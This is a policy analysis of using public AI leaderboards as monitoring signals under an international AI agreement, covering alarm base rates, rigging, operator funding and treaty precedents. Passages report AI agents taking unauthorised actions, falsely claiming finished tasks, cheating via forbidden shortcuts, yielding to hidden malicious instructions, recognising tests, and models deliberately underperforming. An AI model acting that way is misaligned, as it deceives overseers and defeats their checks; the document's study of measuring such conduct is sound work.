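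The testers are not neutral either. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quoted the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates". China would have good reason to reject such results as evidence under an agreement. Epoch AI, which is not a government body, offers a partial check with a cybersecurity version of its index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses that index to place Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models, a lag at the upper end of UK AISI's range.

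## Deciding what a ranking may trigger in an agreement

When the parties draft the agreement, they decide what a score may lead to once an analyst has corrected it and compared it with government tests. A ranking could serve as background on the pace of progress, a tip-off for closer inspection, a trigger for a review or consultation, or evidence of a breach. A wrong score does more harm in each successive role, so the parties should require stronger evidence of its accuracy for each one.

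### What each role requires

| Role | Accuracy | Independence | Access to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | The trend over a year is right, give or take a few points | Known biases are tolerable | Published scores, dates and intervals |
| Tip-off | An alarm makes a breach clearly more likely, even if most alarms are false | Errors differ from those of compute monitoring | The same, plus answers from the developer about variants and settings |
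| Trigger | The error is small beside the margin over the agreed value, and the method stays fixed | No party can move the score cheaply, and the operator gains nothing from the result | All votes or test outputs, open to an auditor |
| Evidence of a breach | False findings are very rare | The operator answers to all parties equally | The model itself, its settings and its training records |

Arena and Artificial Analysis are both good enough for background monitoring. Artificial Analysis is the better guide to the pace of progress because its tests still separate the leading models, while Arena's text ranking showed almost no gain for Anthropic's models between February and November 2026. Arena is useful for noticing new developers, as it was with DeepSeek.

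Both rankings can also provide tip-offs about released models, as long as checking a tip-off takes few resources. Staff who follow up will want to know how many variants the developer tested and which settings it used. Neither ranking's operator can force a developer to answer, so the agreement would have to require it.

Error in the score is a serious problem for a trigger. Suppose the parties must consult when a model exceeds an agreed Arena score, and they want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm for a model exactly at the limit. With 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6.3 points, so the trigger has to be set 1.645 × 6.3, or about 10 points, above the limit. A model would then need a true score about 21 points above the limit to set it off 95% of the time. In the table that IT之家 reproduced on 30 November 2026, only 26 points separated first place from tenth.

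A trigger based on "the leading model" would be no easier to apply. Gemini 4 Carbon led that table with 1,527 points, plus or minus 10, and Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1,520, plus or minus 5. If those are 95% intervals, two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 22% of the time. The Artificial Analysis index has less random error, but any fixed limit on it would lose its meaning the next time the index changed version.

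Neither ranking can serve as evidence of a breach, because the operators see only a model's answers. The parties could make a score count as evidence by writing it into the definition of a breach, for example by banning the release of any model that scores above 60 on a named index. But Baker and colleagues point out that even when inspectors can prove that a model scores below a limit, someone still has to show that the limit addresses the danger that concerns the parties. The operator could also change what counts as a breach by changing a test.

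### How many alarms would be real

No agreement of this kind exists, so nobody knows how often a ranking would catch a breach. The following figures are assumptions to illustrate the calculation.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 frontier models, 50 involve a breach. This example initially assumes that all 1,000 appear on a public ranking. If an alarm based on that ranking catches 60% of the breaches and falsely flags 10% of the compliant models, it flags 30 breaches and 95 compliant models. Only 30 of the 125 alarms, or 24%, are real.

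If only 30% of the breaches reach a public listing, because developers keep the other models private, then 15 breaches are listed and the alarm catches nine. The 95 false alarms remain, so about 9% of alarms are real, and 82% of all breaches go undetected. The last two rows of the table show what happens if the body acts only when the first signal is confirmed by an independent second one that also catches 60% of breaches and falsely flags 10% of compliant cases.

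| Case | Breaches flagged | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Breaches missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All breaches listed, one signal | 30 | 95 | 24% | 40% |
| 30% of breaches listed, one signal | 9 | 95 | 9% | 82% |
| All breaches listed, two signals | 18 | 9.5 | 65% | 64% |
| 30% of breaches listed, two signals | 5.4 | 9.5 | 36% | 89% |

The second signal is six times as likely with a breach as without one, so it raises the odds of a breach from 30:95 to 180:95. Requiring this signal means the body acts on fewer breaches. Staff can avoid some of this loss by keeping the unconfirmed alarms on file, since about 12% of them would still be real breaches in the first case.

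Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more breaches. Catching every listed breach would raise the share of real alarms in the first case from 24% to only 34%, while falsely flagging 2% of compliant models instead of 10% would raise it to 61%. Alarms also become less credible as compliance improves. If only 1% of models involved a breach, fewer than 6% of alarms would be real at the original detection and false-alarm rates.

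A monitoring body can estimate the false-alarm rate before any agreement begins by applying its alarm rule to past rankings. No capability limits were in force in 2025, so every alarm the rule would have raised that year counts as false. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek's R1 would probably both have triggered alarms under most rules. R1's sudden rise was genuine, but it broke no agreement.

The number of inspections allowed each year also affects the chance of finding a breach. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. If 24% of alarms were real and inspectors always recognised a breach, inspecting three alarms a year would find at least one breach in 56% of years, and inspecting seven would do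 so in 85%. If only 9% of alarms were real, those chances would fall to 24% and 47%. Daley stresses that neither government got its number from a seismologist, because each was deciding how much doubt it could accept.

The calculation also shows that a ranking alone is far from enough evidence to declare a breach. Suppose the parties want to be 95% sure before they do so. If they start from a 5% probability, the odds have to rise from 1:19 to 19:1, a factor of 361. An alarm with the accuracy assumed here multiplies the odds by 6, so the parties would need four independent signals of that strength.

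### What makes a second signal independent

The rise from 24% to 65% depends on the two alarms being independent among compliant developers and also among developers in breach. For example, compliant developers who set off the first alarm must be no more likely than other compliant developers to set off the second.

A second public ranking rarely meets this condition. Suppose it flags 90% of the breaches that the first ranking caught, but also 70% of the first ranking's false alarms, because both rankings respond to the same training method or the same practice on public tests. For every 30 real alarms and 95 false ones from the first ranking, the second would confirm 27 real and 66.5 false, so the share of real alarms would rise only from 24% to 29%. Both rankings would also miss the same unreleased models.

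Physical evidence is a better candidate for a trigger than a ranking. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods, none of them a capability ranking. A state can use some of them without the suspect's permission, including energy monitoring, which infers how much computing a data centre does from its electricity use, and customs data, which can reveal a sudden rise in chip imports. Tuning a model to win votes cannot affect either. But energy figures may reveal only large violations, and an adversary can disguise a data centre as another heavy user of power. Wasil and colleagues hope that the strengths of some methods will cover the weaknesses of others, which will work only if the methods fail in different circumstances.

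Evidence can also lose its independence when the people who provide or assess it know about the ranking. An inspector who knows that a model has just jumped to second place may read an ambiguous power record as suspicious, and a whistleblower may come forward only after reading about the jump. A body can partly prevent this by having a separate team assess the physical evidence without telling it about the jump.

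### How treaty use would change the ranking

Once a score has consequences under a treaty, every party has a new reason to influence it, so the error rates measured beforehand no longer apply. None of these calculations account for that change.

A developer near a limit wants a low score or none. Its rival may want that developer to score high, because a false alarm could open the developer's data centres to inspectors. Daley stresses that the access that reassures one state also exposes the other's secrets, such as how fast it can mobilise computing power. A state could therefore rig votes for its rival's model and then demand an inspection. This would take little effort compared with espionage, since a few hundred dishonest votes can move a newly listed model by tens of points.

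If evasion cut the share of breaches caught from 60% to 30%, and sabotage raised the false-alarm rate from 10% to 15%, an alarm would be only twice as likely with a breach as without one. Even if the ranking covered every breach, only about 10% of alarms would be real.

Secret weights would make it harder for developers to know which tests to aim at, but Artificial Analysis could not keep its weights secret for long if it went on publishing results for each test. Its index has nine weights that add up to 100%, so only eight are unknown. Anyone with the results and total scores of eight suitably different models could solve for them, with a few more models to allow for rounding. Secrecy also wouldn't stop a developer from lowering its total score by 10% by doing 10% worse on every test, whatever the weights, and it would prevent an accused party from checking the calculation. Secret questions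 are more useful than secret weights. If the parties still want secret weights, they could deposit them with a neutral body and publish them a year later.

Using several rankings makes sabotage harder. Suppose two independent rankings each catch 60% of breaches and falsely flag 10% of compliant models. If both had to flag a model to trigger an alarm, they would catch 36% of breaches and falsely flag 1% of compliant models. If either were enough, they would catch 84% and falsely flag 19%. Real rankings are not independent enough to achieve either result, but requiring both would still force a saboteur to deceive voters on one site and manipulate held-out tests on another.

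Restricting the ranking to tip-offs is the best of these replies because it lowers the reward for manipulation. It works only if tip-offs don't automatically lead to inspections, since developers and rivals respond to the actual consequences. For example, an inspection body could give each declared site a 10% chance of random inspection a year and raise that to 20% after a tip-off. A state that rigged votes to trigger a tip-off about its rival would then raise the rival's chance of inspection by only ten percentage points, and a developer that kept its score low would still face the 10% chance.

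### Arena as an operator

Arena began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and now sells evaluations to the laboratories it ranks. The service, AI Evaluations, started in September 2025 and gives developers and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. Its annualised revenue passed $30 million in December, according to LMArena (2026), and $100 million the following June, according to *$100M in eight months*, an announcement by Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos. In October, investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to ITHome (IT之家).

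Angelopoulos does not say how much revenue comes from ranked laboratories and how much from other customers, which a treaty body would need to know. LMArena's January announcement names OpenAI, Google and xAI among those that use its evaluations to improve their models. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that customers pay by usage rather than by recurring subscription. A large laboratory could therefore cut its spending soon after a result it disliked, which gives it more leverage than it would have under a long contract.

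The investors are also connected to the laboratories. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the October round. Lightspeed had led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025, and Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI.

None of this shows that Arena favours its customers, and there is no sign that a laboratory can pay for a higher score. Arena also has a strong commercial reason to be honest, because its evaluations would lose much of their value if buyers stopped trusting the ranking. The more likely problem is that laboratories buying detailed analyses of what Arena's users prefer can learn to please those users better than other laboratories, and the ranking would then record the difference as quality.

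A body that lost confidence in Arena would struggle to replace it. The only other start-up of the same kind, Yupp, closed in March 2026. The French government's compar:IA is a public alternative, but the largest study of it covered 137,293 votes, while Angelopoulos claims that Arena has more than 82 million.

On 8 October 2026, the day it announced the new investment, Arena launched the Alignment Index, which ranks AI agents by how reliably they behave. The index uses real sessions to measure whether an agent takes unauthorised actions, attributes statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claims to have finished a task. According to ITHome, Arena argued in its funding announcement that fixed tests stop working once a model notices it is being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use. Arena said it was starting to take on that role.

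Rankings of how often AI models misbehave are closer to what worries governments than rankings of users' taste in answers, and observing ordinary sessions reduces the problem of models recognising a test. But three such rankings from autumn 2026 disagreed. Several OpenAI models led Arena's preliminary list, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ranked Opus 5.5 first on CheatBench, which measures how often agents take forbidden shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives its cheating rate as 11%, against 39% for the next best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. On a third list, from the start-up Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes least often, at 0.8%, against 4.1% for Opus 5.5, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

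The rankings measure different kinds of misconduct and may cover different versions, so all three could be right. "The model ranks first for alignment" is therefore too vague to trigger any consequence in an agreement. The parties would have to name a measure of a specific behaviour, such as unauthorised actions per thousand sessions.

### Minimum conditions for an operator

A ranking's operator should accept at least five conditions before the ranking is used for more than background. Arena does not fully meet any of them. Artificial Analysis partly meets the first because it tests models that are already available and has no private vote-based trials to disclose.

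- **All scores published.** This includes private variants, whose ratings went only to their developers under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* of 2024. If immediate publication would reveal commercial plans, the operator could give the scores to the treaty body at once and publish them after six months.
- **Raw votes open to audit.** LMArena claimed in its 2025 policy that anyone could audit the ranking, although it releases only a fraction of its data. An auditor needs all the votes, the discarded ones, and a code for each voter that hides the person's identity. Users' prompts contain private information, so the full records should go to a bound auditor and not to the public.
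- **Frozen versions.** The operator would keep one version of the tests, filters and formulas unchanged for a set period, such as a year, and run the next version alongside it for three months. A longer freeze would give developers more time to learn the tests.
- **Notice of changes.** Arena announced its changes of May, September and October 2026 as or after they took effect. Sixty days' notice would let the body prepare a link between old and new scores. It would also let a developer time a release to land under the friendlier version, which is another reason to run both versions at once.
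- **Funding independent of monitored parties.** Payment in kind counts too. Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. One of those models did worst of all on resisting hidden malicious instructions, giving way 94.3% of the time, so the partnership evidently did not buy a good result there. A treaty should not depend on that happening every time.

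The funding condition is hard to satisfy because the states in an agreement are also the ones being monitored. If the United States and China both fund the ranking, either can threaten to stop. Compulsory contributions under a fixed formula, agreed several years ahead, would weaken that threat but not remove it.

Artificial Analysis would also need to open its accounts before a treaty body relied on it. It changes its method as often as Arena does, but it could meet the condition on frozen versions more easily, because Arena cannot have last year's voters vote again.

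### How existing law uses this kind of evidence

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already combines a compute threshold with benchmarks. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model meets or will meet this condition, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

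Benchmarks mainly matter for models below the threshold. The Commission may designate such a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists the criteria it must consider, including benchmark results, number of parameters, training data, compute used and number of users. This route could cover a model like Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which may have been trained with about half the threshold amount of compute and still scored near much larger models.

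A benchmark therefore helps to start a review under the Act, but an authority makes the decision. The Act does not name any ranking. The developer of a designated model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, and can later ask for a reassessment. This is a sensible model for using a ranking as a trigger, but it relies on a single Commission that can investigate and courts that can review its decisions, and two rival states would have neither.

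The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, is the nearest precedent for using tip-offs. Wasil and colleagues note that it routinely uses satellite images to evaluate what states tell it and to plan inspections. The IAEA also collects news reports, scientific papers and trade data. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives it wider access, the IAEA must let the state explain an inconsistency before drawing any conclusion.

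A public tip-off can prompt an inspection well before a formal finding, as it did in Iran. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group publicly described two undeclared nuclear sites. IAEA inspectors visited one of them, Natanz, in February 2003. The agency's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, after the inspectors had gathered their own evidence.

The IAEA can compare outside information with declarations, which an AI body would lack at first. A high score is much more informative if the developer has declared its training runs. If its largest declared run used 10²⁴ operations but its new model matches others that took a thousand times as many, staff can ask the developer about that specific discrepancy.

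Treaties also differ in what a signal can trigger automatically. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, lets a state request an on-site inspection based on seismic and other monitoring data, but at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council must approve it. Baker and colleagues similarly advise requiring several parties to approve any enforcement when a monitoring tool could also be used to enforce the rules. A ranking trigger should follow the same principle by obliging the agreement's council to meet and vote.

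### Reciprocal warning and sealed tests

A warning agreement would lower the stakes. In Daley's reference case, the United States and China would declare any training run above a set amount of compute in advance and let it be monitored, but neither would have to stop developing. A jointly run secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request access when evidence suggested a breach. The parties would agree beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

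Public rankings fit this arrangement better than they fit a limit on capabilities. A high score would break no rule, so developers would have less reason to hide strong models. A surprising score would only prompt a question about which declared run had produced it. The arrangement depends on both states preferring warning to surprise, and Daley acknowledges that a state expecting a decisive and lasting lead would not have that preference.

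The treaty body could also replace public rankings with sealed tests of its own. The parties would deposit an encrypted set of questions and a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change to them. The developer would deposit a fingerprint of its model's parameters. Staff would run the test on a small cluster of chips that both sides had inspected and secured, and release only the agreed result. Further checks in the data centre would show whether the model in use there had the same fingerprint.

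Amodo writes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that verification tools could let a company prove that the model running on particular chips, even one used only internally, has passed certain evaluations, without revealing the model's parameters or the test questions. Amodo builds hardware for this purpose, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. The work is at an early stage, and Amodo's own pilot uses a single rack of chips. Baker and colleagues expect that developers will be able to get around the hardware-based layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress.

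Sealed tests would cover declared models that no public ranking lists, under settings that the parties had chosen. The results would not depend on votes that could be rigged or on a need to please customers. The tests would not cover undeclared models, and a declared model could still underperform on purpose. The parties would also have to write the questions together, which is difficult for the most important subjects because a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains information that neither side wants to share.

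CAISI and UK AISI already run official tests, but one party's agency cannot judge another's compliance. Daley suggests starting joint technical work before political positions become fixed. His example is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that the nuclear test-ban treaty later adopted. For AI he wants much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with parallel national exercises. American and Chinese testers could start by running the same new questions on the same open-weight model and comparing their scores. This would show how far their methods agree without either side revealing a secret model.

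### The case for leaving private rankings out

There is a good argument that an agreement should not mention private rankings. They add little information. Assuming 30% of breaches reach a listing, an alarm is only 1.8 times as likely under a breach as without one, and using rankings in a treaty would probably reduce that figure. Rankings also come late, because a model gets a score only after training ends. Wasil and colleagues want warning signs that come before a violator gains a meaningful advantage. Daley writes that detecting a run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

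False alarms also do political damage. Daley describes how opponents of a nuclear test ban used real technical doubts to keep raising the standard of proof. A ranking would give opponents of an AI agreement new material every week, such as a rival's model climbing five places or a method change moving every score.

Financial regulators used to write the grades of private credit-rating agencies into their rules, so that a bank's required capital could depend on them, even though the companies that issued the bonds paid for the grades. Many top-rated mortgage securities then failed in the financial crisis of 2008. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the US Congress told federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings in their regulations. The EU kept ratings in many of its rules but made the agencies register and put them under a public supervisor. An AI agreement has no such supervisor, so following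 the US approach and keeping rankings out of its rules is more realistic at present.

Leaving rankings out of an agreement also protects their value as signals, because they are most informative while developers compete for customers on them. The parties' intelligence agencies will read them even if the agreement doesn't mention them. But if every government uses rankings privately, none has to record the version, allow for the margin of error or hear the accused developer's explanation.

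The argument is convincing against naming Arena or Artificial Analysis in a trigger, but much weaker against using their rankings as tip-offs. An agreement could name neither, let its secretariat consult any public information, and adopt the IAEA's rule that staff must ask the party for an explanation before drawing a conclusion. The secretariat could then stop using a ranking that became unreliable without the parties having to renegotiate the treaty.
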